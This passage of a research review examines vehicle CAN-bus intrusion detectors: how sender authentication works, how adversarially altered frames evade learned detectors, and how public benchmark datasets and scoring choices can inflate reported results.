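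Older vehicles are difficult to convert. *CINNAMON* (2021), which proposes extending SecOC, notes that every communicating ECU needs the module. AUTOSAR aims to allow protection as an add-on for existing systems, but a carmaker would still have to install software and keys in each unit that exchanges protected messages.

*Covert Channel-Based Transmitter Authentication in Controller Area Networks* (2019) describes a way to save payload space. Each unit encodes its tag and counter in small variations in the gaps between frames, and a monitor decodes them. The tags arrive much less often than the frames, so receivers may act on false data before the monitor notices.

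### When the attacker controls the genuine sender

All of these methods detect frames sent by the wrong unit, so they cannot detect false frames from an attacker who has full control of the genuine sender.

| Evidence | False frames from another unit | False frames from the genuine sender |
|---|---|---|
| Clock skew | Wrong, unless the attacker emulates it | Correct |
| Voltage | Wrong, unless the attacker has corrupted the detector's training | Correct |
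| Tag and freshness value | Invalid, unless the attacker has the key | Valid |
| Payload | May contradict other signals | May contradict other signals |

Researchers acknowledge that identifying the sender may not stop an attacker who controls the genuine sender. In Cho and Shin's threat model, a strong attacker can read everything in a unit's memory, including its keys. Ying and colleagues call a masquerade "trivial" if the attacker fully controls the genuine sender, and Krishnamoorthy and Nandha exclude compromised units from their threat model. Storing the key in a protected chip would stop an attacker from copying it to another unit, but the compromised software could still use the chip to authenticate false values.

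The 2025 survey says that methods based on physical characteristics can detect most compromised ECUs, but this is true only of a compromised ECU that uses another ECU's CAN ID. In ROAD's accelerator attack, the car's own ECUs sent all the frames, so a check of the sender would have found nothing wrong.

The value of identifying the sender depends on which ECUs an attacker can compromise. Bhatia and colleagues note that attackers cannot directly compromise some ECUs, such as the engine and brake control units. An attacker who gets in through the entertainment or telematics unit then has to impersonate them, and checking the sender is useful against that impersonation. But Bhatia and colleagues also cite researchers who remotely compromised the gateway, body control and autopilot units of a Tesla, so a carmaker can't assume that important units are out of reach.

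If the genuine sender is compromised, only the content of its frames can reveal the attack. Serag and colleagues warn that judging whether a value is plausible often requires a model of the whole vehicle, which remains a difficult problem. Authentication can make this judgment easier if it lets each unit send valid frames only under its own CAN IDs. An attacker who controls one unit then cannot falsify the related signals that other units send, so those signals can still be used to check the compromised unit's values. A key shared by the whole group would remove this benefit, because the compromised unit could forge the other units' frames.

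## Attackers who know or can imitate the detector

A gradual change or a replay evades many detectors because it happens to preserve what they measure, so the attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in the car. An attacker can also target a particular detector by altering an attack's payloads until the detector's anomaly score falls below its alarm threshold. The altered frames may not evade other detectors.

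The methods for finding such alterations come from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. An attacker has less freedom with CAN traffic, because even a slight change to a payload may alter the data it carries to the car, whereas a slightly altered picture still looks the same to a person. The attacker also has to fit the false frames to the genuine traffic already on the bus.

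The argument that these alterations make learned detectors unsafe rests on four claims:

- Evasive versions of attacks exist.
- They also evade a detector that the attacker has never seen.
- They still do harm.
- The attacker can produce them in time.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can do without the claim about unseen detectors, but needs the other three.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge

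Longari and colleagues examined all four claims in 2025, using the six payload-based models that they had also tested on unaltered gradual changes and replays. They distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the detector's structure, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has only the training data, and a black-box attacker has none of these. Grey-box and black-box attackers have to train a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that whatever evades it also evades the real detector.

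White-box knowledge normally requires an insider or a deep compromise of the system, so Longari and colleagues consider the black-box attacker more realistic. However, a manufacturer would probably install the same detector in every car of a model, so one leaked copy would expose all of those cars to white-box attackers.

Other papers use the same terms differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks* (Longari, Noseda and colleagues, 2023) defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows the detector's learning algorithm but not its training data, the reverse of the 2025 definition. *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a black-box attacker who can send frames in the car and see how the detector classifies them. This attacker learns more about the detector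 than the 2025 black-box attacker, who never sees its output.

### How far recall fell

On the ReCAN data, alterations lowered recall by up to 60 percentage points in the white-box tests, 39 in the grey-box tests and 43 in the black-box tests. Each figure is the worst result from many combinations of model, attack and alteration method. Averaged over all the attacks and both datasets, the three alteration methods lowered recall by 8, 20 and 31 points in the white-box tests, and none lowered it by more than about 10 points in the grey-box or black-box tests.

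The table shows each model's average recall over the seven attacks in the study, five on ReCAN and two on Car Hacking. The figures for altered attacks are also averaged over the alteration methods.

| Model | Unaltered attacks | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CANdito | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Short LSTM | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
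| Long LSTM | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Short GRU | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long GRU | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

CANdito lost about 5 points in the white-box tests, the one-frame autoencoder lost 20, and the four predictors lost 21 to 24. Longari and colleagues conclude that autoencoders resist alteration better than predictors, but the one-frame autoencoder did little better than the predictors, so CANdito's resistance probably comes from its particular design. CANdito gives the latest frames in its window no special weight, whereas each false frame a predictor accepts becomes part of the input for its next prediction.

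CANdito's recall on masquerade replay fell from 0.36 to 0.12 in the worst white-box case, a larger drop than any predictor's, so it was not the most resistant model in every test.

The losses on Car Hacking, where all six models had caught every unaltered attack, were erratic. Two of the three alteration methods had no effect on any model. The third lowered recall by as much as 86 points, far more than the maximum on ReCAN, with alterations so small that their average size often rounds to zero. CANdito had the largest loss, with a recall of 0.14 on the false-gear attack in one grey-box test, although the paper's text describes it as the only model that nothing evaded on this dataset. Longari and colleagues suspect that the results are unusual because the data is simple, with most signals almost constant.

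The 2023 study by Longari and colleagues shows that the type of payload also matters. They tested seven detectors on CAN IDs from the same car as in ReCAN. Altering payloads that followed a strict pattern had almost no effect on recall, because changing even a few bits broke the pattern. Recall fell by up to 50 points when payloads varied more freely. The search often failed to find any evasive version of a payload. A manufacturer therefore can't describe a detector's robustness with one number for the whole car.

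### Evading a detector the attacker has not seen

The 2025 results support a weak form of this claim. Alterations that evaded a surrogate often evaded the real detector too, but much less reliably than alterations made for the detector itself. The most effective method lowered average recall by 31 points in white-box tests and by 10 in both grey-box and black-box tests, so having the detector's training data made almost no difference on average.

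In the 2023 study, attackers who knew the learning algorithm but not the training data also did about as well as attackers who knew neither. Together, the two studies suggest that a manufacturer most needs to keep the trained model secret. Keeping only the type of detector or the training data secret would protect much less.

The 43-point black-box loss occurred under conditions that happened to favour the attacker. The target and the surrogate were both one-frame autoencoders, and the attack gradually moved a signal to zero. In this attack, the predictors also lost up to 42 points when the surrogate shared their design, compared with about 20 for other designs. Across all their tests, however, Longari and colleagues found no clear advantage from a shared design, and a black-box attacker would have to guess the design anyway.

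The black-box tests may also make transfer look easier than it would be in practice. The surrogate and the detector were trained on separate recordings of the same car. A real attacker might have to record a different car of the same model, with its own wear, equipment and driver.

Zenden and colleagues used recordings from a Hyundai Sonata to test whether attacks transfer between detectors with very different designs. They altered frames to evade a simple neural network, then presented the same frames to three other detectors. Two of these also lost accuracy, including an ensemble of five machine-learning models that classify each frame by majority vote. The alterations did not help the attack evade the third, an LSTM that predicts each frame from earlier ones.

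The LSTM may have resisted the attack because the researchers altered each frame separately and did not try to preserve the relations between successive frames, which left evidence of the attack in the sequence. In the 2025 study, Longari and colleagues tailored their alterations to detectors that read sequences, and their two LSTM predictors lost an average of 24 points in the white-box tests.

### Whether the altered attack still does harm

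A detector that misses an altered frame has failed only if the frame is still harmful. Longari and colleagues plotted examples of altered signals and found three recurring outcomes. Some attacks evaded the detector and kept their intended effect. In others, the search failed for part or all of the sequence, so the detector still raised an alarm. The rest evaded the detector but lost their effect, because the altered signal was close to the value that the silenced unit would have sent.

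Gradual-change attacks, which falsify one signal and replay the others in the frame, often lost their effect. A false value that contradicts the other signals raises the anomaly score, so lowering the score can push that value back towards the truth until the result is almost the same as no attack. The study counts this as a loss of recall, but the detector has in effect limited how far the attacker could go.

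The 60-point loss is also less alarming in this light, because it occurred in the attack with random values, which attackers usually use to probe a system and which has no particular effect to preserve. The most altered signal in each frame moved by an average of 76% of its range. In gradual changes, the largest white-box loss was 50 points, with an average alteration of 13% of the range. An alteration of that size might hardly matter, or it might cancel most of the attack, depending on how far the false value was from the true one.

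The 2023 study measured alteration by the number of bits changed, typically one to three per payload. Longari and colleagues assumed that changing a few bits would barely affect what an attack does, but acknowledged that this doesn't always hold. The number of changed bits is a poor measure of whether an attack still works, because the effect depends on which bits change. In an eight-bit speed signal, changing the first bit moves the value by half its range, while changing the last moves it by less than half a percent.

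Some alterations made attacks easier to detect. Some replayed payloads no longer matched normal traffic after alteration, and the one-frame autoencoder's recall on injected replay rose from zero to as much as 7%. Recall rose by up to 17 points after grey-box alterations of the attack that moves a signal to zero, but a difference between the test sets may explain the largest increases better than the alterations do, because the average alteration in those cases rounds to zero.

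As in the tests on unaltered attacks, no vehicle responded to the false values. Longari and colleagues call this the most significant limitation of the 2025 study.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports a simulation that includes the vehicle's response. False measurements moved the simulated car out of its lane while five learned detectors raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time, close to their normal rate of 1%. The paper also concludes that ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, can give the same risk rating to attacks that detectors catch and attacks that they miss, because its ratings cover impact and feasibility but not detectability.

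### Whether the attacker can act in time

Finding an evasive payload takes repeated runs of a detector, which is hard to do at the speed of CAN traffic. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether sequences altered in advance would still evade the predictors when an attacker used them later. The sequences did so reliably for only two of the 12 CAN IDs. The researchers didn't know what those two IDs control, so they couldn't judge how much harm an attacker might do with them.

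The test excluded CANdito because too few sequences had evaded it completely. The paper's conclusion that prepared attacks are "often possible" seems too strong, given that 10 of the 12 CAN IDs were mostly unsuitable. But the result doesn't rule out these attacks in general, because it depends partly on how quickly an attacker can compute, and a single suitable CAN ID could be enough if it carries an important signal.

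### False alarms and missed attacks on ROAD

An attacker may also want a detector to raise false alarms, so that drivers or manufacturers stop trusting it. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested both aims on ROAD by altering normal frames to trigger alarms and attack frames to avoid them. The five detectors it tested learn from labelled attacks and judge each frame separately by its eight payload bytes. One is a neural network, and the others use decision trees, which classify a frame through a series of yes-or-no tests.

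The detectors mostly resisted attempts to induce false alarms. At most 1.8% of the altered normal frames triggered one, and the rate was usually below 1%. That is robust for a classifier but could still be a serious nuisance in a car. At the 1.8% rate, an attacker who altered frames sent every 10 milliseconds would cause almost two false alarms a second.

Missed attacks increased far more. The table compares three of the detectors before any alteration and after the strongest one. "Extra trees" and "random forest" both combine many randomised decision trees.

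| ROAD attack | Extra trees: missed before | Missed after | Random forest: missed before | Missed after | Neural network: missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 2% | 4% |
| Maximum speedometer | 3% | 19% | 3% | 53% | 25% | 21% |
| Reverse light on | 2% | 50% | 2% | 93% | 11% | 46% |
| Reverse light off | 43% | 99.7% | 44% | 99.7% | 63% | 86% |

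Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees held up best overall under these gradient-based attacks, which use the gradient, or slope, of a neural network's error. They report that extra trees generally missed less than 60% of altered frames, but missed nearly all of them in the reverse-light-off attack. Extra trees clearly did better than the other tree-based detectors on the first three attacks in the table. Their advantage over the neural network is much less clear, because the network missed fewer altered frames in both reverse-light attacks.

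The comparison also favours the trees, because only the neural network faced alterations tailored to it. Decision trees have no gradient to follow, so the researchers computed the alterations on the network and reused them on the trees. Alterations designed for extra trees might do more damage.

In Hossain and Moriano's most dramatic result, the neural network missed every altered frame in the coolant-temperature attack, though there were only six. It had already missed all 88 unaltered ones, so the alteration can't have made it any worse. In the correlated-signal attack, no altered frame met the researchers' rules for a valid CAN message, so there is no result for missed frames.

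Hossain and Moriano discarded altered frames that broke the rules, so the figures before and after alteration cover partly different frames. This may be why the neural network appears to do better on the speedometer attack after alteration. They do not claim that the altered frames keep their physical effect, so some of the frames that the detectors missed may no longer have set the speedometer to its maximum or switched a light.

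### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the designer retrains the detector on data that includes altered attacks labelled as attacks. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an LSTM that classifies ten-second windows of signals from a Kia Soul. The paper tested the detector against four alteration methods, two of which, called A and B here, also supplied training examples. Some versions of the detector trained only on hard examples, which they could not yet classify confidently.

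| Altered examples in training | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy on the same kind of alteration | Accuracy on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 1–37% |
| Method A | 97.9% | 99.5% | 64–96% |
| Method A, hard examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99–99.5% |
| Method B | 99.5% | 99.5% | 15–98% |
| Method B, hard examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93–99.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training protected the detector well against the kind of alteration it had trained on, but sometimes very poorly against others. After training on method B, it classified only 15% of the windows correctly under one of the other methods. Selecting hard examples largely solved this problem in the test, but lowered performance on unaltered data by half a percentage point.

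These results are promising, but the task was small and fairly easy. The test set had 189 windows, so a single window corresponds to about half a point. The false data consisted of random values within each signal's normal range, which are easier to detect than a gradual change. The researchers also added small disturbances to the test inputs as an extra defence, so adversarial training may not fully explain the results.

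The test is also far too small to measure false alarms. About half of the windows were normal, and even if a detector raised no false alarms on 95 normal windows, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a detector that judged one window a second would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour.

Zenden and colleagues found that adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of their alterations, but it slightly worsened performance on unaltered traffic and raised the neural network's false positive rate. They used the same alteration method for training and testing, so their result doesn't show how well the retrained detectors would work against a new method.

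In 2025, Longari and colleagues warned that the extra false alarms from adversarial training could make a detector unusable, though they did not test the method. Adversarial training also requires labelled attacks, so a designer can't apply it directly to a detector such as CANdito, which learns only from normal traffic.

### Combining detectors

Combining several models makes a detector harder to evade only if the models don't all fail on the same frames. The five models in Zenden and colleagues' ensemble all use the same features, and frames altered to evade a separate neural network also evaded the ensemble's majority vote. The random forest tested on ROAD, also an ensemble, missed 93% of the altered frames in the reverse-light-on attack.

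Combining detectors that read different inputs is more promising. One of Zenden and colleagues' detectors reads only the order of CAN IDs, so changes to payload bits had no effect on it. It could still detect the attacks in that test because they added frames to the bus, but it would miss a well-timed masquerade, which leaves that order unchanged.

The LSTM's resistance suggests that a detector that reads sequences can complement one that reads single frames. But the LSTM was also the weakest of the four detectors on unaltered traffic in two of the four test sets, so a designer would have to decide how much weight to give its alarms. Accepting an alarm from any one detector catches more attacks but also collects every detector's false alarms. Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but an attacker then needs to evade only some of them.

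Longari and colleagues also discuss simplifying the input, for example by smoothing signals or rounding their values, to remove small alterations before they reach the detector. This can also remove evidence of an attack. If a detector excludes certain features to become more robust, an attacker can make changes that affect only those features.

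## How far benchmark scores show robustness

Researchers usually support a new detector with a high score on a public dataset. Concluding from that score that the detector would protect a car requires two inferences. The first is that if it catches the recorded attacks, it will also catch other attacks of the same kind. The second is that it will keep doing so on the road, in more than one model of car and without constant false alarms. Koltai and colleagues' June 2026 comparison tests the first inference directly and part of the second.

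### Five detectors on seven datasets

Koltai and colleagues rebuilt five published detectors, trained them only on normal traffic and ran them on seven public datasets. Two are CANet and CANShield, the neural networks that look for contradictions between signals. A third stores short runs of CAN IDs, and a fourth uses association rules to learn which vehicle states usually occur together. The fifth is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal traffic using CAN IDs, message frequency and other statistics. The researchers mostly kept the default settings, arguing that a detector needing a lot of retuning for each new car would be hard to deploy.

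CANet and CANShield faced attacks that change signal values without adding frames. Three of the datasets contain such attacks:

| Dataset | CANet: F1 | CANet: balanced accuracy | CANShield: F1 | CANShield: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCAN | 88% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| ROAD | 16% | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| CrySyS | 31% | 66% | 27% | 59% |

CANShield and CANet looked equally good on SynCAN, but CANShield was far ahead on ROAD and CANet was somewhat better on CrySyS. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have preferred either detector or neither.

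Some of the fall in F1 may come from the datasets having different proportions of attacks. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on that proportion, and it also fell, though less steeply. CANet's F1 was lower on ROAD than on CrySyS, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher.

Both detectors score lower on ROAD than on SynCAN, which is surprising because ROAD's masquerade attacks are less subtle. They switch signals abruptly to false values, such as the highest speed the speedometer can show. The normal traffic seems to affect the scores more than the subtlety of the attacks does, since a detector can only detect a small contradiction if it can predict the genuine values closely.

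CANShield also scored much lower than in its original evaluation. Shahriar and colleagues had measured an AUC of about 1.00 on every ROAD masquerade, while Koltai and colleagues obtained between 0.75 and 0.80 over the whole ROAD dataset. The lower result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the original CANShield averages three networks that cover different lengths of time, and the runs that Koltai and colleagues published used only the shortest. However, they had also tried the longer ones and seen no improvement.

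### The SVM's high score on ROAD

The other three detectors were tested mainly on injected frames. The table gives F1 followed by MCC, which is zero for a detector that does no better than chance. The CIDv2 dataset covers an Opel, a Renault and a test bench, which the table lists separately.

| Test data | Association rules | Order of CAN IDs | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 80%, 0.00 | 58%, 0.00 | 87%, 0.78 |
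| CIDv2, Opel Astra | 30%, 0.00 | 30%, 0.19 | 79%, 0.81 |
| CIDv2, Renault Clio | 89%, 0.88 | 23%, 0.22 | 85%, 0.85 |
| CIDv2, test bench | 64%, 0.45 | 44%, 0.26 | 82%, 0.81 |
| Car-Hacking | 99%, 0.98 | 69%, 0.47 | 98%, 0.96 |
| CrySyS | 97%, 0.97 | 90%, 0.89 | 95%, 0.94 |
| DAGA | 95%, 0.56 | 99.9%, 1.00 | 98%, 0.10 |
| ROAD | 68%, 0.27 | 63%, 0.12 | 96%, 0.93 |

The SVM scored an F1 of 96% on ROAD, the dataset that researchers use to test detectors on masquerades, but according to an appendix to the paper, it was given only ROAD's injected frames. In ROAD's targeted attacks, one false frame follows each genuine one. This doubles the frequency of the attacked CAN ID, and frequency is one of the SVM's features. The score is therefore no evidence that the SVM can detect a masquerade. Nor does it show that the SVM is better than CANShield, which scored 66% on a different set of attacks from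 the same dataset.

The same caution applies to the CrySyS dataset, where these three detectors scored between 90% and 97% while CANet and CANShield scored about 30%. Its injected and masquerade attacks falsify the same two signals in the same ways. They differ mainly in that injection adds frames, which makes the attack much easier to notice.

All five detectors did well on data their designers had used. The detector that stores runs of CAN IDs was nearly perfect on DAGA, a dataset its designers had published with the method, but barely better than chance on ROAD.

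### Scores for replay and signal manipulation

Koltai and colleagues also grouped the results of these three detectors by attack. The scores are F1:

| Attack | Association rules | Order of CAN IDs | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 86% | 41% | 94% |
| Random frames | 79% | 15% | 43% |
| False frames under a chosen CAN ID | 65% | 29% | 90% |
| Signal manipulation | 70% | 37% | 34% |
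| Replay | 51% | 26% | 3% |
| Suspension | 14% | 4% | 6% |

In this study, "replay" means adding frames with recorded payloads to the bus, and "signal manipulation" means adding frames with altered signals. The researchers did not break down results by attack for CANet and CANShield because the ways of altering a signal varied too much between datasets. The study therefore has no score for masquerade replay.

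The figures for injected replay are hard to reconcile with the table by dataset. The SVM scored 98% on DAGA, whose attacks include replays, but only 3% on replay overall. The framework can score single frames or whole windows, and the discrepancy may arise because the two tables use different levels. The table by dataset uses whichever level was "best available", but the researchers don't say which level they used for each attack.

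They conclude that replay and suspension are much harder to detect than flooding. For suspension, that is probably true only of these three detectors, because the simple interval check described earlier caught close to 100% of suspension attacks when at least two frames were missing.

### Clean signals, parked cars and edited recordings

Hanselmann and colleagues built SynCAN to resemble real traffic, with 10 CAN IDs, 20 signals, and about 16.5 hours of data for training and 7.5 hours for testing. They found the synthetic traffic "somewhat 'cleaner'" than real traffic. ROAD has hundreds of signals that behave very differently from one another. Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet's design, which merges all signals into one shared description of the vehicle, suits a small set of similar signals better than a large, varied one. They tried other settings for both detectors on ROAD and CrySyS,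 with only minor gains.

In the Car-Hacking dataset, the normal and attack recordings differ even where no frames are being injected. The Korean laboratory that made OTIDS recorded the dataset on a Hyundai Sonata and released it in 2018, and it appears to be the most widely used in the field. It has about 500 seconds of normal driving and four long attack recordings, each with 300 injection bursts of three to five seconds. Verma and colleagues decoded some of the signals and found that the car was not being driven during the attacks, whereas it was moving in the normal recording.

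The difference between parked and driving recordings can distort a score in either direction. A detector that learned only from driving may raise false alarms because a parked car is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both may instead learn that a stationary car means an attack, a rule that would work very well on the test data but be useless on the road. Verma and colleagues also found a long silence after the last burst in each recording, lasting 22 seconds in one case and roughly 50 minutes in the other three. They think the bus had gone into standby. Cutting the recordings before the silence solves this second problem but leaves the difference between parking and driving.

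In *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts of this kind by training decision trees on common datasets and reading the learned rules. Many of the rules relied on statistical quirks of the dataset and had no meaningful connection with an attack. In a flooding attack, for example, the false frames usually carry a top-priority CAN ID that genuine units hardly ever use, so one test of the CAN ID can separate all the attack frames from the normal ones. The results cover only detectors that classify one frame at a time, and Lazeski and colleagues call them preliminary.

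Editing recordings after a drive can also leave traces. CIDv2 contains false frames added by hand, with timestamps adjusted to fit. On a real bus, each frame's arrival depends on the priorities of the other waiting frames, so hand-made timing may be wrong in ways that a detector can learn. An early masquerade simulator from the CrySyS laboratory in Budapest could change only whole bytes and had to change all the chosen bytes in the same way. Adding one to both bytes of a 16-bit signal would move its value by 257 steps instead of one. A detector could score well on such a "gradual" change just by detecting large jumps.

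The laboratory built its newer dataset more carefully. Gazdag, Ferenc and Buttyán (2023), in *CrySyS dataset of CAN traffic logs containing fabrication and masquerade attacks*, describe 26 recordings of normal driving in towns, on country roads and on motorways, with 18 CAN IDs and 78 signals. The attacks alter the vehicle's speed and engine speed in six ways: a constant value, a replay of earlier values, a fixed offset up or down, and an offset that slowly grows in either direction. They created the injection attacks by playing the recordings back on a small test network and adding real frames, and the masquerades by editing only the payloads, which kept the original timing.

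The dataset also has versions in which both signals change at once. Gazdag and colleagues included these to challenge detectors that compare signals. Earlier tests of such detectors left this case out, and the 2026 comparison doesn't separate these attacks from the ones on a single signal.

CrySyS has 1,248 attack recordings, but they are less varied than this number suggests. Each of the 26 drives appears in 48 attacked versions, and 15 of the drives are simple manoeuvres of about 30 seconds. The same laboratory's 2024 grouped-signal detector, which had a recall of 83%, was also developed with this dataset. The 2026 comparison did not include this detector, so it may have had the same advantage as the other five of being tested on the dataset used to develop it.

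Easy attacks dominate the older datasets partly because researchers concentrated on those attacks. In the 2019 review, only 7% of detection methods addressed masquerades. According to Koltai and colleagues, a later survey of 102 studies found that many researchers had moved on to masquerades, but many of them still use the older datasets or private ones. Verma and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to test a payload-based detector on attacks that disrupt timing and ignore the timing. They cite their own earlier work as an example.

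### How scoring can inflate a result

Koltai and colleagues warn that scoring by window, which counts a whole window as an attack if it contains even one false frame, can make a detector look better than it is. Their own one-second windows each held about 1,600 frames.

Suppose that an attacker sends 100 false frames in a second, and a detector has a 5% chance of flagging each of them. If one flagged frame is enough to flag the window, the detector catches the window 99.4% of the time. Its recall is 5% by frame and over 99% by window. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one normal frame in 1,000 would flag about 80% of normal windows of 1,600 frames. (Real errors tend to come in clusters, so both percentages would be lower in practice.)

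A test set with plenty of normal windows would expose those false alarms, but some datasets have hardly any. In DAGA, the attack frames are so dense that every window longer than a second contains at least one. This explains how the SVM could have an F1 of 98% on DAGA but an MCC of only 0.10. A detector that flagged every window would also have an F1 of 98% if about 96% of the windows contained attacks.

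The choice of threshold can also inflate a detector's score. For detectors that produce an anomaly score, Koltai and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1. Finding that threshold requires labelled attacks, which a manufacturer would not have for a new attack. When they tried fixed percentiles as thresholds for CANet, its F1 never exceeded 9% on ROAD or 7% on CrySyS, compared with 16% and 31% in the main comparison. On CrySyS, its recall stayed below 17% at every threshold they tried, although its AUC was close to 0.80. Some of the gap in F1 may again come from scoring frames in one case and windows in the other.

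Published scores are sometimes wrong. Koltai and colleagues had planned to include a sixth detector, SAIDuCANT (2020), which checks message timing against a specification. When they rebuilt it, they found that the true positives and true negatives appeared to be swapped in its published table. The designers confirmed the inconsistency, and the corrected scores differed substantially. By then, many other papers had cited SAIDuCANT.

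An invented example shows how much such a swap can change the scores. A test has 100 attacks and 900 normal items, and a detector catches 50 of the attacks and clears 890 of the normal items. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 83%. If the counts of caught attacks and cleared normal items are swapped, recall appears to be 95% and precision 99%. Accuracy is 94% either way, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the error.

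### Other cars and longer drives

CIDv2 allows a fairly clean test of whether a detector's score carries over to another car, because it includes the same attacks on the Opel and the Renault. The association-rule detector had an MCC of 0.88 on the Renault and almost exactly zero on the Opel, while the SVM's score barely changed. Since the attacks were the same, Koltai and colleagues attribute the difference to the two cars' normal traffic. Two cars are a very small sample, but they show that a good score on one model does not guarantee a good score on another.

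Public datasets are also far too short to measure the low false alarm rates that matter to drivers. ROAD has about three hours of normal traffic and CrySyS about two and a half. The Korean Survival Analysis dataset covers three cars but has only 60 to 90 seconds of normal driving for each. If a detector raised no false alarms in three hours, its true rate could still be as high as one per hour, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a detector raises fewer than one per 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

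Many tests are crude because better data is difficult to produce. Verma and colleagues explain that a realistic masquerade attack takes advanced hacking skills and usually has to be developed separately for each car. It can endanger people or permanently damage an ECU, and a test track or dynamometer is expensive. Researchers may also face a lawsuit or have to delay publication while a carmaker fixes a vulnerability.

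### The case for shared benchmarks

A flawed dataset may still be useful for comparing detectors, since all of them face the same flaws. Agbaje, Olufowobi and colleagues (2022) argued this in *A Framework for Consistent and Repeatable Controller Area Network IDS Evaluation*, where they ran eight detectors on OTIDS under the same conditions. The alternative is often no comparison. In *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data and introduction of the ROAD dataset*, Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of 65 papers on anomaly detection for connected vehicles, only four of which compared the new method with a baseline.

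Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025), in *can-sleuth*, tested 16 machine-learning detectors on six datasets. The standard deviation of the F1 scores was 0.24 on can-train-and-test, a newer dataset that they favour, and 0.23 on Car-Hacking. So even Car-Hacking separates strong detectors from weak ones by a wide margin. But a wide spread doesn't show what the strong detectors are good at, because if a dataset contains a shortcut, detectors that exploit it will outscore those that don't.

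Koltai and colleagues stress that the ranking of detectors changed from one dataset to another, and for CANet and CANShield it clearly did, but their results also offer some support for shared benchmarks. On injected frames, the SVM had the highest MCC, or one within about 0.03 of the highest, on every test set except DAGA. This is useful to anyone choosing a detector for injected frames, as is knowing that the SVM can fail badly. It took several datasets to show both, because the SVM ranked last on DAGA.

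Low scores can also be more informative than high ones. A detector that misses ROAD's conspicuous masquerade attacks is unlikely to catch subtler ones in the same car, but one that catches the conspicuous attacks may still miss a slow drift. The main reservation is that a low score may reflect a poor reconstruction of the detector or unsuitable settings, and the 2026 comparison can't fully rule out either.

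### Proposals for better tests

Koltai and colleagues want every benchmark to include several datasets and different vehicles, separate scores for each type of attack, and measures that remain meaningful when attacks are rare, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They have published their code so that other researchers can add a detector and run it under the same rules. They also want standard figures for running time and memory use, and tests against attackers who adapt to the detector, which they say have received little attention.

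Reporting a separate score for each type of attack would be the easiest improvement, and it would have prevented the misunderstanding about the SVM and ROAD. The labels would have to state whether false frames replace the genuine ones or are added to them, because "replay" can mean either. Sharmin, Mansor and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection*, go further by setting out the choices a researcher makes in designing a test, so that readers can see which ones might have affected the result.

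Testing a detector on unfamiliar vehicles can reveal whether it has overfitted to one type of vehicle. Kidmose and colleagues report that the test sets in can-train-and-test allow this check, while the three Italian datasets in their comparison, including DAGA, do not. They also examined whether the training and test data in those three datasets depend on each other. Such dependence can raise a detector's score because the test traffic closely resembles the training traffic.

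Lazeski and colleagues doubt that better datasets will be enough and argue for detectors that combine machine learning with the vehicle's specifications and expert knowledge, which would give an engineer a reason for each alarm. Carmakers are best placed to build these because they already have the signal maps that outside researchers have to estimate. They could also run a detector silently in ordinary cars for thousands of hours to count its false alarms, since public datasets are too short for this.
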